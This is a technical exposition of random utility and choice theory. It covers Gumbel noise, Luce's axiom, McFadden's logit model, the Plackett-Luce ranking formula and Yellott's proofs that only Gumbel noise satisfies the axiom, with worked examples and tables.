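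### The value of the winning item

The highest noisy score in a choice set is again a Gumbel variable. It is at most x when every noisy score is at most x, and multiplying the separate probabilities gives

exp(−v_1 e^(−x)) × exp(−v_2 e^(−x)) × ... = exp(−V e^(−x)) = exp(−exp(−(x − log V)))

This is a Gumbel distribution with the same scale as before and location log V, where V is the sum of the weights. The highest of several normal variables, by contrast, is not normally distributed.

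Maddison, Tarlow and Minka (2014), in *A\* Sampling*, state this result and also that the highest noisy score is independent of which item attains it. Starting the integral in the Holman-Marley proof at t instead of zero shows why. The probability that item i wins and that its wait is longer than t is then (v_i/V) × e^(−Vt). The first factor depends only on the item and the second only on the time, so the length of the winning wait gives no information about which item won.

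With weights 4, 2 and 1, the winning value has location log 7, or 1.946, and mean 2.523. The mean is the same whether A, B or C wins. C's noisy score averages only 0.577 overall, but it averages 2.523 when C wins, which happens one time in seven. With normal noise, by contrast, a very high winning value suggests that the item with the higher score produced it.

Luce's axiom in its original form follows from this independence. Let R be a subset of S, and let i be an item in R. The person picks i from S when i is the best item in R and the best item in R beats everything in S outside R. These two events are independent, because which item is best in R is independent of how good the best one is. The probability of picking i from S is therefore P(R from S) × P(i from R), as the axiom requires. For example, knowing that a diner chose fish over meat doesn't help predict which fish dish the diner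 chose.

Heckman gives a second proof of the Holman-Marley theorem, using the distribution of the maximum. The proof treats all of item i's rivals as one item whose value is the highest of theirs. That value is a Gumbel variable with location equal to the log of the rivals' summed weights, so the logistic formula for pairs applies and gives the probability of choosing i as v_i / (v_i + the sum of the rivals' weights).

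The log of the summed weights, log V, also measures how good a choice set is as a whole. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that if the noise is shifted to have mean zero, log V is the expected value of the winning item. Duplicates distort this measure, as they do the choice probabilities. Adding the blue bus to the train and the red bus, each with weight 1, raises log V from log 2 to log 3, although the commuter has no new way to travel. Log V rises because the model gives the blue bus its own independent noise, and so another chance of a high value.

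### The scale of the noise

The theorem assumed noise with scale 1. Suppose the scale is s instead, the same for every item. Dividing all the noisy scores by s does not change which is the largest, and it leaves standard Gumbel noise added to scores of u_i/s. The axiom still holds, but the weights become

v_i = e^(u_i/s)

This raises every weight to the power 1/s. The next table keeps the scores of A, B and C fixed and changes only the scale.

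| Scale of the noise | Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16, 4, 1 | 0.762 | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 2, 1.41, 1 | 0.453 | 0.320 | 0.227 |

As the scale shrinks towards zero, the probability that the person picks A approaches one, and as it grows, all three probabilities approach one third. Machine learning researchers call this scale the temperature.

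Choices reveal only the ratios u_i/s. Someone with scores twice as far apart and noise twice as large has the same choice probabilities in every choice set. Analysts therefore set s to 1 by convention, just as they fix the origin of the scores. The convention matters when they compare groups, because a group whose fitted scores are further apart may have stronger preferences or may only have less noise. Betancourt points out that if one assumes that several people share the same scores and differ only in how noisy they are, their choices determine the ratios between their noise scales, though not the scales themselves.

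### McFadden's logit model

Holman and Marley's theorem takes the scores as given. An economist who wants to forecast how many commuters will use a railway that does not yet exist has no choices from which to estimate its score. Daniel McFadden met a problem of this kind in the mid-1960s, through Phoebe Cottingham's work on how officials choose routes for highways. By 1974 he had developed a general method, now known as conditional or multinomial logit, which makes each score depend on things the analyst can measure:

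u_i = β_1 z_i1 + β_2 z_i2 + ... + β_K z_iK

The z's are item i's attributes, such as its price and travel time, and the β's are coefficients that are the same for every item. With Gumbel noise, the probability of choosing item i is e^(u_i) divided by the sum of e^(u_j) over all items j on offer.

Suppose the coefficients are −0.5 per dollar and −0.05 per minute, so that commuters will pay a dollar to save ten minutes. A train costs $2 and takes 40 minutes, a bus costs $1 and takes 60, and driving costs $5 and takes 25. The scores are −3, −3.5 and −3.75, which give probabilities of 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. A planned ferry would cost $3 and take 30 minutes. Its score is −3, so the model predicts that 32% of commuters will take it. This forecast depends heavily on the axiom, which implies that the ferry draws passengers from the train, the bus and the car in proportion to their existing shares.

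McFadden also changed what the noise represents. For Thurstone it was one observer's variation between occasions, but an economist usually sees each person choose only once. McFadden pointed out that a single person who draws new values on each occasion is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different values, from which the researcher draws at random. In the second interpretation, each person chooses consistently, and the noise represents differences in taste that the analyst has not measured.

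To estimate the coefficients, the analyst looks for the values that make the observed choices most probable. If a person picks item i, the logarithm of that choice's probability is

u_i − log(sum of e^(u_j) over the items on offer)

The first term is linear in the coefficients, and the second is a logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is convex. The first minus the second is therefore concave, and so is the log-likelihood, which sums this difference over all the observed choices. A computer search therefore cannot get stuck on a false peak. If the attributes vary enough to tell the coefficients apart, the log-likelihood is strictly concave and has at most one best set of coefficients. McFadden notes that its curvature does not depend on which items people actually chose, which further simplifies the computation. At the peak, the average attributes of the chosen items equal the averages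 that the model predicts. There may be no finite peak if some combination of attributes predicts every choice perfectly, because larger coefficients then always fit better.

Much of the appeal of Gumbel noise was that it made choice probabilities easy to compute. McFadden's survey also considers normal noise that can be correlated between items, which avoids the problem with similar options, but the resulting choice probabilities have no simple formula. In 1976, evaluating them numerically was easy for three options, took a lot of computation for four or five, and was impractical for more. Logit required only exponentials and a division, whatever the number of options.

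McFadden's survey traces at least three largely separate lines of work that led to the formula, including one in biological testing that began with John Gurland, Ilbok Lee and Paul Dahm in 1960 and another that led to the econometrician Henri Theil in 1969. McFadden's own line started from Luce and Marschak, which is why it came with a theory of choice. Luce's axiom alone does not imply that scores are linear in attributes. Breitmoser (2021), in *An axiomatic foundation of conditional logit*, shows that if every option has some chance of being chosen, McFadden's form requires three invariance assumptions besides the axiom.

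### A partial converse

When Luce and Suppes reported Holman and Marley's theorem, they conjectured that the Gumbel was the "only reasonably well behaved example" of noise that satisfies the axiom. Yellott in 1971 and McFadden in 1974 independently found similar proofs that if a Thurstone-type model satisfies the axiom in choice sets of every size, its noise must be Gumbel. Each proof needed an extra assumption; McFadden's covered only a restricted class of distributions.

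McFadden assumed that the noise is "translation complete". Roughly, this means that if two functions of the noisy score have the same average over the noise at every value of the score, they must be the same function. Normal and Gumbel noise meet this condition, but some distributions do not. In terms of waiting times, Yellott required e^(−X) to have a positive density at zero, so that very short waits are not vanishingly rare.

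The 1974 proof established that Gumbel noise is necessary for Luce's formula only when the noise is translation-complete. In his 1976 survey, McFadden omits this condition and calls Gumbel noise "necessary and sufficient" for the formula. Yellott proved necessity without the condition in 1977.

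## The product formula for full rankings, 1959 to 1975

Luce's axiom covers only single choices. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, a person who satisfies the axiom picks A from all three with probability 4/7 and, in a separate choice, picks B over C with probability 2/3. The axiom allows the person to rank differently from how they choose, so the probability that they rank the three A, B, C need not be 4/7 × 2/3.

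Luce therefore added a second assumption in 1959, his Ranking Postulate, or successive-choice assumption. It says that a person ranks a set by choosing the best item, then choosing the best of the remaining items as if only those were on offer, and so on until one item is left. The choices are independent, so an earlier choice affects a later one only by removing an item.

An experimenter can test the two assumptions separately. Skvoretz, Windell and Fararo (1974) did so in *Luce's Axiom and Occupational Prestige* by asking people to compare occupations in pairs or to rank them by prestige.

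### The formula

Number the items from first place to last. The axiom gives the probability of each choice, and the successive-choice assumption allows the probabilities to be multiplied:

P(1, 2, ..., n) = v_1/(v_1 + v_2 + ... + v_n) × v_2/(v_2 + ... + v_n) × ... × v_(n−1)/(v_(n−1) + v_n)

The numerator of each factor is the weight of the item chosen, and the denominator is the total weight of the items still available. Statisticians call this the Plackett-Luce model, after Luce and R. L. Plackett. Plackett published it in 1975 in a paper titled *The Analysis of Permutations*. In a 1988 thesis with the same title, Dansie writes that Bradley and Terry had suggested the version for three items as an extension of their model for pairs.

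With weights 4, 2 and 1, the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | First choice × second choice | Probability | Decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4/7 × 2/3 | 8/21 | 0.381 |
| A, C, B | 4/7 × 1/3 | 4/21 | 0.190 |
| B, A, C | 2/7 × 4/5 | 8/35 | 0.229 |
| B, C, A | 2/7 × 1/5 | 2/35 | 0.057 |
| C, A, B | 1/7 × 2/3 | 2/21 | 0.095 |
| C, B, A | 1/7 × 1/3 | 1/21 | 0.048 |

Over a common denominator of 105, the numerators are 40, 20, 24, 6, 10 and 5, which add to 105. Adding the probabilities of the relevant rankings also gives the pairwise probabilities. A stands above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, which together have probability 70/105, or 2/3. B stands above C with probability (40 + 24 + 6)/105, or 2/3, and A stands above C with probability (40 + 20 + 24)/105, or 4/5.

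Pairwise data alone were consistent with any probability between 0.333 and 0.533 for the order A, B, C, even if a single random utility model produced both the choices and the rankings. The product formula gives a probability of 0.381.

The same pairwise probabilities give different ranking probabilities if the person builds the ranking in another way. Marden's *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data* (2017) describes a procedure in which the person compares every pair independently, reports a ranking if the results are consistent, and starts again if they form a cycle. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, the three comparisons are consistent with probability 37/45, and the procedure gives the order A, B, C with probability 16/37, or 0.432. The procedure also changes the pairwise probabilities, since A beats B with probability 0.667 in a single comparison but ranks above B with probability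 0.703 in the final ranking. The two possible cycles are equally likely, and A beats B in only one of them, so discarding both removes a larger share of B's wins than of A's.

The successive-choice assumption also fixes the sequence in which a judge fills the places. A judge might instead choose the best and worst items first and the middle ones last. Mollica and Tardella (2014), in *Epitope profiling via mixture modeling of ranked data*, extend the model to cover such judges by estimating the sequence from the data.

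### Sorting Gumbel scores

Gumbel noise leads to the same formula without a second assumption. The model adds an independent Gumbel draw to each item's score and ranks the items from the highest noisy score to the lowest. This is the same as ranking them from shortest to longest by the waiting times used to prove the Holman-Marley theorem.

Suppose that A's clock rings first, at time t, while those of B and C are still running. The density of this event is 4e^(−7t). The probability that B's clock then runs for at least another s units of time is

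P(T_B > t + s, given T_B > t) = e^(−2(t + s))/e^(−2t) = e^(−2s)

This is the probability that B's clock would run for at least s from the start. The same holds for C, so at time t the two remaining clocks begin a new race with their original rates, whatever t was. B wins this race with probability 2/3. The probability of the order A, B, C is therefore

∫ 4e^(−7t) dt × 2/3 = 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21

with the integral running from zero to infinity. With more items, the remaining clocks start afresh after every ring, and each ring adds one factor to the product.

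Ranking five items by sorting their noisy scores takes five noise terms, while ranking them by successive choices with fresh noise each time takes 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 14. Marden points out that these two procedures generally give different ranking probabilities and calls it amazing that they agree for Gumbel noise. He is inclined to think the agreement is "a bit of a fluke" rather than a sign of a deep connection. The waiting times at least explain it, because exponential waits are memoryless, so reusing the old noise terms gives the same ranking probabilities as drawing new ones.

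The result also gives a simple way to simulate rankings. Adding Gumbel noise to the scores and sorting them once produces a random draw from the Plackett-Luce model. In the draw tabulated earlier, B had the highest noisy score and C the lowest, so the ranking is B, A, C. Over many draws, this ranking appears 8/35 of the time.

Mollica and Tardella describe another way to draw a ranking, which they credit to a 1980 work by Silverberg. A vase holds an unlimited number of balls, with 4/7 of them labelled A, 2/7 labelled B and 1/7 labelled C. The label on the first ball drawn takes first place. Drawing continues until a new label appears, and that label takes second place. If A came first, the next new label is B with probability 2/3, as in the formula. The contents of the vase never change, which corresponds to the assumption that choosing A does not alter how much the person likes B or C.

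### Rankings of a subset

Suppose a person ranks ten films and a researcher looks only at the order of four of them. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the order of those four follows the product formula with their original weights, because ignoring six clocks in the race does not change when the other four ring.

The property also follows from the formula alone. Take m items with total weight V, and write F(1, 2, ..., m) for the probability that the formula gives to that order when no other items are present. Now add an item k with weight w. The original items can appear in the order 1, 2, ..., m in two ways:

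- Item k comes first, with probability w/(V + w), and the others follow in the right order with probability F(1, 2, ..., m).
- Item 1 comes first, with probability v_1/(V + w), and items 2 to m then appear in the right order, with k somewhere among or after them.

Assume that the property holds for shorter lists. The probability that items 2 to m appear in the right order is then F(2, ..., m), whether or not k is present. Since F(1, 2, ..., m) = (v_1/V) × F(2, ..., m), the two cases add up to

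w/(V + w) × F(1, 2, ..., m) + V/(V + w) × F(1, 2, ..., m) = F(1, 2, ..., m)

The property is trivial for a list of one item, so by induction it holds for lists of every length. Repeating the step covers any number of extra items. For a subset of two items, the property gives the Bradley-Terry formula.

This allows researchers to use rankings that are only partly known. In *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) train language models to write programs and check each program with several tests. A program ranks above another if it passes every test that the other passes and at least one more. If the first of three programs ranks above the third, and the second is not comparable with either, three full rankings are possible. Under the Plackett-Luce model, their probabilities add up to e^(u_1)/(e^(u_1) + e^(u_3)). The second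 program's score cancels, so it has no effect on what the model learns from this comparison.

A researcher can get a person's ranking of a subset by asking for it directly, or by asking for a ranking of all the items and deleting those outside the subset. Li, Nicholls and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking*, call preferences context-independent if both methods give the same probabilities. The Plackett-Luce model has this property, so the researcher doesn't need to know which method produced the data.

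Context independence is weaker than Luce's axiom, as Li and colleagues note. Every random utility model satisfies it as long as removing an item leaves the values of the others unchanged. Some reasonable ranking models do not. Suppose a person always puts A above C, has no other preferences, and picks at random among the orders that respect this one. With three items, those orders are ABC, ACB and BAC, so A ranks above B with probability 2/3. If C is removed, that probability falls to 1/2.

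### Top-k lists

People often rank only their favourites. The probability of an ordered list of the best k items is the product of the first k factors of the formula, because it is the sum of the probabilities of all the full rankings that begin with that list. These rankings share the first k factors, and the product of the remaining factors in each is the probability of one order of the other items. The probabilities of all those orders sum to one.

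For example, if an item D with weight 1 is added to A, B and C, a person lists A first and B second with probability 4/8 × 2/4 = 1/4. The orders ABCD and ABDC each have half that probability. In the race, an observer who leaves after k rings sees a top-k list.

The probability that an item comes last is harder to calculate than the probability that it comes first. With the original three items, C comes last with probability 8/21 + 8/35 = 64/105, or 0.610, and no single product of choice probabilities gives this figure. With more items, one has to add the probabilities of many rankings or use an alternating sum over subsets. This difference between first and last place is the first sign that ranking from worst to best gives a different model.

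Each factor is the probability of a choice, so a method for analysing choices also works on rankings. A ranking of four items counts as three choices, made from four, three and two items. The ranking's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-likelihoods of these choices, so it is concave in the scores, as in McFadden's logit model. Economists call this method rank-ordered logit. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, applies it to people's rankings of several models. It also reports a second analysis that uses only the model each person ranked first, which discards every factor after the first.

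### When one set of values produces choices and rankings

With other kinds of noise, sorting the noisy scores still gives every ranking a probability, but that probability is generally not a product of choice probabilities. In the earlier example with exponential noise, B and C have equal scores and A beats C with probability 3/4. From all three, the person picks A with probability 7/12, and B and C with probability 5/24 each.

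Successive choices would give the order BAC a probability of 5/24 × 3/4 = 5/32, or 0.156. With sorting, the three orders that put A above C (ABC, ACB and BAC) have a total probability of 3/4, and the two that put A first (ABC and ACB) have a total of 7/12, so BAC has a probability of 3/4 − 7/12 = 1/6, or 0.167. A person who ranked by successive choices would put A above C with probability 7/12 + 5/32, or 0.740, but picks A over C with probability 0.75 when offered only those two.

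Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, explains why such a mismatch must occur. Suppose that a single random utility model produces both choices and rankings, so that a person picks i from a set exactly when i ranks above everything else in it. Suppose also that rankings satisfy the successive-choice assumption. Let U be the full set, and let S be U without item k. The best item in S is i if i comes first in U, or if k comes first and the person then chooses i from S. Therefore

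P(i from S) = P(i from U) + P(k from U) × P(i from S)

and solving for P(i from S) gives

P(i from S) = P(i from U)/(1 − P(k from U))

The denominator is the probability that the pick from U is one of the items in S, so this is Luce's axiom. Yellott gives the argument for three items. It works for any number if the successive-choice assumption holds for rankings of every set, because items can be removed one at a time.

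Ranking records by successive choices would contradict the pairwise choices of Debreu's listener. If the listener picks Debussy from the three records with probability 3/5 and each Beethoven recording with probability 1/5, successive choices rank Debussy above the second Beethoven recording with probability 3/5 + 1/5 × 3/5 = 0.72. But when offered only those two records, the listener picks Debussy with probability only 0.6. A listener who decides on a composer first would rank both Beethoven recordings above Debussy or both below.

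The converse is also true for three items. B stands above C in the orders ABC, BAC and BCA, and B comes first in BAC and BCA, so

P(ABC) = P(B from {B, C}) − P(B from {A, B, C})

With weights 4, 2 and 1, this is 2/3 − 2/7 = 8/21, as in the table. For any weights, the right-hand side under the axiom is v_B/(v_B + v_C) − v_B/(v_A + v_B + v_C), which simplifies to the product formula. So for three items, within a single random utility model, the axiom and the successive-choice assumption imply each other.

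With four or more items, choice probabilities no longer determine ranking probabilities. Yellott shows this with two models whose probabilities differ for each of the 24 orders of four items but match for every choice. Changing the probabilities of only four orders is enough. If the four items are equally good, each order has probability 1/24. Doubling the probabilities of ABCD and BADC to 1/12 and reducing those of ABDC and BACD to zero leaves every choice probability unchanged. This is because the winner of a choice among these four orders may depend on whether A is above B or on whether C is above D, but never on both, and each of those comparisons is still equally likely to go either way.

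The axiom still holds, with equal weights, and one random utility model produces both the choices and the rankings. But the order A, B, C, D now has probability 1/12, whereas the product formula gives 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24. Luce therefore needed his extra assumption even for someone who picks and ranks according to the same values.

Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen (2020), in *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, found a single condition on rankings that leads to the formula. When the items are divided into two groups, S and T, the order within T must be independent of whether S fills the top places in a particular order. The four-item example violates this condition because C is above D only half the time overall, but always when A and B take the top two places in that order. If people also choose from a set by taking the item highest in their full ranking, Luce's axiom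 follows as well.

Another way to restore the equivalence is to require the noise to have the same joint distribution whatever the scores are, as Thurstone-type models do. In these models, A is chosen when the noise difference X_j − X_A is less than the score difference u_A − u_j for every rival j. If the scores can take any values, the choice probabilities determine the joint distribution of the noise differences. That distribution and the scores together determine the probability of each ranking. Yellott used this to prove that two such models with the same choice probabilities also have the same ranking probabilities. So if such a model satisfies the axiom for all scores, it gives the same ranking probabilities as Gumbel noise, and the product formula holds for any number of items.

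### Plackett's 1975 paper

Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, started from rankings instead of single choices. A set of r items has r! possible orders, and their probabilities must add up to one, which leaves r! − 1 free parameters. That is 23 for four items and 3,628,799 for ten, which is too many to estimate from ordinary data. Plackett therefore arranged a series of models in which the number of parameters rises in stages from zero to r! − 1, so that an analyst can use the simplest one that fits.

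In the model with no parameters, every order is equally likely. The first stage is the product formula, which requires r − 1 ratios of weights. Marden explains that Plackett presented it as a model of a horse race. Each horse's weight is its probability of winning, and once the winner is removed, the same weights determine the remaining horses' chances of finishing second. David Harville had applied the formula to racing in 1973.

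The second stage lets each choice depend on the item chosen just before it. Dansie gives Plackett's formula for four items, which in the present notation is

P(ABCD) = P(AB first) × P(BC first)/(P(BC first) + P(BD first))

Here "AB first" means that A comes first and B second. In the second stage, after A and B have taken the top two places, the odds of C against D for third place are the same as they would be for second place if B had won. In the first stage, these odds are v_C/v_D whatever came before. The third stage lets each choice depend on the previous two items, and so on.

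| Items | Product formula | Second stage | Third stage | All orders free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 11 | 23 | 23 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 | 59 | 119 |
| 10 | 9 | 89 | 719 | 3,628,799 |

The parameters of the second stage measure how the winner affects the race for second place. For a winner a and two other items b and c, the parameter is

log[(P(ab first)/P(ac first))/(P(b first)/P(c first))]

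It is zero if b is favoured over c as strongly for second place as for first. If these parameters and those of the later stages are all zero, the model reduces to the product formula.

Such effects may appear in elections, because a voter who ranks one candidate first may be more likely to rank another from the same party second. Plackett applied his models to voting data from local council elections in England and Wales, which Upton and Brook had studied.

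Dansie showed that every stage can also be described as a race between exponential clocks. In the second stage with four items, each of the 12 ordered pairs has its own clock, and the first to ring decides the top two places. If the clock for (A, B) rings first, the clocks for (B, C) and (B, D) then decide third place. The ranking doesn't come from sorting one random value for each item, as it does in the first stage.

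Dansie also criticized the jumps in the number of parameters between stages. With three items, the analyst must choose between two parameters and five. With more items, the number of parameters grows quickly, and an analyst who suspects a link between only two items must also add the parameters for all the others.

A data set in the thesis shows how the first stage can be tested. In a vehicle trial, 800 people ranked several cars, and Dansie analysed the order of three of them. Cars 1 and 3 were new experimental models, and car 2 was already on sale. Fitting the product formula by maximum likelihood gives weights of about 0.306, 0.374 and 0.321, and the following numbers of people for each ranking:

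| Ranking | Observed | Product formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 135 | 132 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 98 | 113 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 152 | 146 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 139 | 153 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 126 | 115 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 150 | 141 |

The chi-square is 5.1 on 3 degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 16% of the time. Equal probabilities for all six orders fit much worse, with a chi-square of 14.7 on 5 degrees of freedom. The largest departure from the product formula is among people who ranked car 1 first. They preferred car 2 to car 3 by 135 to 98, whereas the first-choice votes for those two cars were almost even, at 291 to 276. Dansie fitted a different two-parameter model that allows for this preference, and its chi-square was 3.2, also on 3 degrees of freedom. But he chose the two parameters after seeing which ones mattered in the same data, so the better fit is weak evidence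 against the product formula.

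## Why only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom, 1977 to 1980

Holman and Marley had shown that Gumbel noise satisfies Luce's axiom, but they left open whether any other noise does. Yellott showed in 1977 that only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom for both pairs and triples, whatever scores the items have, although several quite different distributions satisfy it for pairs.

Yellott's theorem requires the noise to satisfy the axiom at every combination of scores, because a single set of items can satisfy it by accident. For example, three items with equal scores each win a third of the time under any independent, identically distributed noise.

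### Noise that matches the axiom on pairs

Adams and Messick proved that noise matches the axiom on pairs only if the difference between two noise terms has a logistic distribution. Yellott proved more generally that two Thurstone-type models give the same pairwise probabilities exactly when their noise differences have the same distribution, apart from a difference in scale. Mirrored Gumbel noise gives the same distribution of differences as ordinary Gumbel noise, so it also matches the axiom on pairs.

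Gumbel and mirrored Gumbel noise are not the only kinds with logistic differences, so the short calculation with three items that rules out the mirrored version does not settle the matter. *On a problem connected with Beta and Gamma distributions* (Laha, 1964) had already shown, in a different context, that there are others. If two independent waiting times, T_1 and T_2, have the same exponential distribution, the first wait's share of the total, T_1/(T_1 + T_2), is uniform between 0 and 1. Laha's results imply that some waiting times that are not exponential also have this property. Setting X = −log T turns them into noise with logistic differences that is neither Gumbel nor mirrored Gumbel.

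Laha's noise has a continuous distribution and finite moments of every order, so it meets all of Yellott's technical requirements. But the formula for its Fourier transform fills at least a page, and Yellott remarked that no one would be tempted to base a theory of choice on such noise. One could exclude it by requiring that, for every n, the noise be a sum of n independent and identically distributed parts. Yellott thought this requirement unjustified, because it would also exclude some acceptable noise, such as the sum of a normal variable and an independent uniform one.

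Normal noise is an exception, because no other noise gives the same pairwise probabilities. This follows from Harald Cramér's 1936 theorem that if the sum of two independent random variables is normal, both variables are normal. In 1927 Thurstone seems to have assumed that a good fit to pairwise data would show that the noise was normal. He was right about Case V, but the theorem that justifies the assumption had not yet been proved.

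Dawkins's threshold theory makes the same predictions as exponential noise for every pair of items, but triples distinguish the two. Each item has a threshold, which is lower for better-liked items. For each choice, a level of excitation is drawn at random, and the person picks at random among the items whose thresholds lie below it. If there are none, a new level is drawn. The least-liked of three items can win only when the level is above all three thresholds, and then it wins a third of the time. Against the best-liked item alone, it would win half the time at those same levels. Its probability of winning the triple is therefore two thirds of its probability of winning that pair, however good the middle item is. In a Thurstone-type model, raising the middle item's score always takes some wins from the least-liked item, so no such model matches the threshold theory on triples.

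### Mirrored Gumbel noise with three items

Let A, B and C again have weights 4, 2 and 1. With mirrored noise, each item's value is u_i − X_i, where X_i is an ordinary Gumbel term. The probabilities are easiest to calculate from the bottom of the ranking up. The item in last place has the lowest u_i − X_i, and so the highest −u_i + X_i. These negated values follow an ordinary Gumbel model with scores −u_i and weights 1/v_i. The chances that A, B and C come last are therefore proportional to 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The same weights apply when choosing the worse of the remaining two items. The order A, B, C requires C to come last and B to rank below A, so its probability is 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21.

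The table gives all six rankings in parts per 105, beside those from the product formula.

| Outcome | Gumbel noise | Mirrored Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 24 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 6 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 5 |
| A first | 60 | 64 |
| B first | 30 | 30 |
| C first | 15 | 11 |

The pairwise totals are the same in both columns, so no amount of pairwise data can distinguish the two models. The models differ in their first choices from all three items. Under mirrored noise, the odds of choosing A over C are 4 to 1 in a pair but almost 6 to 1 when B is also available, which violates the axiom.

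*Best, worst, and best&worst choice probabilities for logit and reverse logit models* (De Palma and Kilani, 2023) gives a general formula for first choices under mirrored noise. With three items, A comes first unless it ranks below B or below C. Subtracting the probabilities of both from 1 twice subtracts the cases in which A is last, so their probability is added back once, which gives 1 − 1/3 − 1/5 + 1/7 = 64/105.

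Suppose an experimenter knows the weights exactly from pairwise comparisons and wants to find out which kind of noise is present. The gap between the models would equal two standard errors after about 320 choices from the three items. About 75 full rankings would be enough, even if the experimenter had to estimate the weights from them. Rankings are more efficient because four of the six orders differ in probability between the models, and two of those four are rare orders whose probabilities change by a large fraction. A reliable test would need about twice as many observations of either kind.

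### Why three items are enough

Yellott's proof that only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom uses characteristic functions, which are the Fourier transforms of probability distributions. Winding the number line around a circle of radius 1, so that each unit of noise covers an angle of t radians, places every possible value of the noise on the circle. The average position of these values, weighted by their probabilities, is the characteristic function at t, written c(t). When t is small, most values land close together and their average lies near the rim. When t is large, they usually spread around the circle and the average moves towards the centre. If complex numbers represent the points of the plane, c(t) is the average of e^(itX), where X is the noise.

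Each point c(t) has a distance from the centre and an angle, and the distances and angles for all t determine the distribution. Adding independent random amounts multiplies their distances and adds their angles. Reversing the sign of the noise keeps each distance the same and reverses the sign of each angle.

A choice between two items depends only on the difference X_2 − X_1, whose characteristic function is c(t) × c(−t). In this product the two angles cancel, leaving only the square of the distance. Pairwise probabilities therefore determine only the distances, not the angles. Yellott later compared the problem to X-ray crystallography, where a diffraction pattern records the strength of each wave but not its phase. Mirrored Gumbel noise has the same distances as Gumbel noise but the opposite angles. Laha's noise also has the same distances, but its angles differ in a more complicated way.

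A choice from three items depends on two differences, X_2 − X_1 and X_3 − X_1. If one knows the probability of choosing item 1 at every combination of scores, one also knows the joint distribution of these differences. Its characteristic function is

c(s) × c(t) × c(−s − t)

If θ(t) is the angle of c(t), the angle of this product is θ(s) + θ(t) − θ(s + t), whose terms do not generally cancel.

Now suppose that some other noise gives the same probabilities as Gumbel noise for all pairs and triples. Choose the unit of its scores so that the two models have the same scores for the same pairwise probabilities. The distances must then be equal, because the pairs match. Let δ(t) be the difference between the two angles at t. Because the triples match as well,

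δ(s) + δ(t) = δ(s + t)

The only continuous solutions have the form δ(t) = bt, where b is a constant. Adding b to every value of the noise turns each point around the circle by the angle bt. The other noise is therefore Gumbel noise shifted by b, and shifting the noise equally for every item does not affect choices.

The argument uses the angle of c(t) at every t, so c(t) must never be zero. For Gumbel noise, the squared distance of c(t) from zero is πt/sinh(πt), which approaches zero as t grows but never reaches it. Any other noise distribution that satisfies the axiom must have the same distances, so its characteristic function has no zeros either. The theorem therefore needs no extra assumption about that distribution, unlike Yellott's and McFadden's proofs from earlier in the decade.

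Other noise distributions do have characteristic functions with zeros, and Yellott could not settle in 1977 whether three items are enough to identify them. He conjectured that they are. Yellott (1978), in *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models*, refuted this with two noise distributions whose densities are

(sin πx/πx)² × (1 + cos 10πx) and (sin πx/πx)² × (1 + sin 10πx)

Only the first is symmetric, yet no experiment on choices among three items can distinguish them. Their characteristic functions are zero except on three separate ranges of t. The angles of the two functions differ on the outer ranges, but these differences cancel wherever the product c(s) × c(t) × c(−s − t) is not zero. Rockwell and Yellott (1979), in *A note on equivalent Thurstone models*, extended the result by showing that for every n, there are two different types of noise that give the same probabilities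 for all choices among n items but not for all choices among n + 1. No other type of noise can match the Gumbel in this way, and the same is true of the normal and exponential distributions, because their characteristic functions are never zero.

### Identical copies of every item

Yellott also found a premise about behaviour that is weaker than Luce's axiom but still leads to Gumbel noise. In his example of coffee, tea and milk, the probability of ending up with coffee should be the same whether the person picks from one cup of each drink or from k identical cups of each, for any k.

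This premise is strictly weaker than the axiom. Debreu's listener, who chooses a composer before choosing a recording, violates the axiom but satisfies the premise, because the listener would pick Debussy just as often if there were ten copies of each of the three records.

Within Thurstone-type models, however, the premise holds only if the noise is Gumbel. Each of the k cups of coffee has the same score but its own noise draw, so only the cup with the largest draw can win. The same is true of the tea and the milk. Offering k cups of each drink is therefore equivalent to offering one of each, with its noise replaced by the largest of k draws from the same distribution.

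For the premise to hold at all scores and for any number of drinks, the new noise must give the same choice probabilities as the old. Yellott proved that two noise distributions can agree on choice sets of every size only if they have the same shape, and here the pairwise probabilities show that they must have the same spread too. So the largest of k draws must have the same distribution as a single draw plus a constant. This is the equation that Fisher and Tippett had used in 1928 to derive the Gumbel as a limit for maxima, and only Gumbel distributions solve it for every k. For the standard Gumbel,

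[exp(−e^(−x))]^k = exp(−k e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − log k)))

so the constant is log k. Every drink gains the same amount, and the choice probabilities stay as they were.

With normal noise, the largest of k draws varies less as k grows, which favours the drink with the highest score. If a person picks coffee over tea two times in three when there is one cup of each, the model predicts that they will pick coffee about 77% of the time with ten cups of each and about 85% with a hundred.

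Bounded noise fails more severely. Suppose the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, and coffee's score is 0.2 higher than tea's. With one cup of each, the person picks coffee with probability 0.68. With ten cups of each, that probability rises to about 0.95. As the number of cups k grows, the largest noise among the coffees and the largest among the teas both approach 1, so the difference in scores decides the choice and the probability of coffee approaches 1. The same happens with any bounded noise, so bounded noise cannot satisfy the premise or the choice axiom, which implies the premise.

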